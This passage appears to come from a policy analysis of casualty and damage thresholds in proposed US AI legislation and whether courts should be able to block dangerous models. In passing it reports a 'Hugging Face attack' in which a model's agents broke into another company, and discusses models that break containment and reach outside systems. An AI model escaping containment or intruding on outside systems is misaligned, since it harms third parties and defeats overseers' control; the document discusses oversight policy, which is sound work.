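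Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always a political compromise and that the Hugging Face attack has changed the debate over them. He says any reasonable person now accepts that such an event should be reported, yet it would not trigger anything because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. He appears to be wrong about reporting under both federal texts, since the FRONTIER Act covers loss of control and Cimino says Anthropic's draft covers models that break containment and reach outside systems. His objection is much stronger for intervention. The government could not order a model stopped solely because its agents had broken into another company. It would still have to show that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was likely to follow.

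Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained of an "enormously high bar" for blocking development or deployment, in criticisms reproduced by Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The bar has two parts, the casualty number and the need to convince a judge first, and easing one would leave the other in place.

Cimino compared the proposed court order to the way the government deals with urgent dangers at work, but that comparison also counts against a fixed casualty number. Under the federal workplace safety act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a district court to stop a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. The act sets no casualty number, so a danger to one worker is enough. The comparison is imperfect, because stopping one dangerous machine is far less disruptive than withdrawing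 a model that millions of people use. A judge should therefore weigh the disruption against the danger, but a fixed number prevents this when the likely toll is below it, such as 40 deaths.

Anthropic's stated aim does not require a number either. Cimino wrote that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. A judge could use test results to decide whether a model fits that description. The FRONTIER Act already requires the organizations that assess the largest developers to apply a similar test. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. Congress could give judges the same test without the floor of 51 casualties, which would let them block model A and allow model B.
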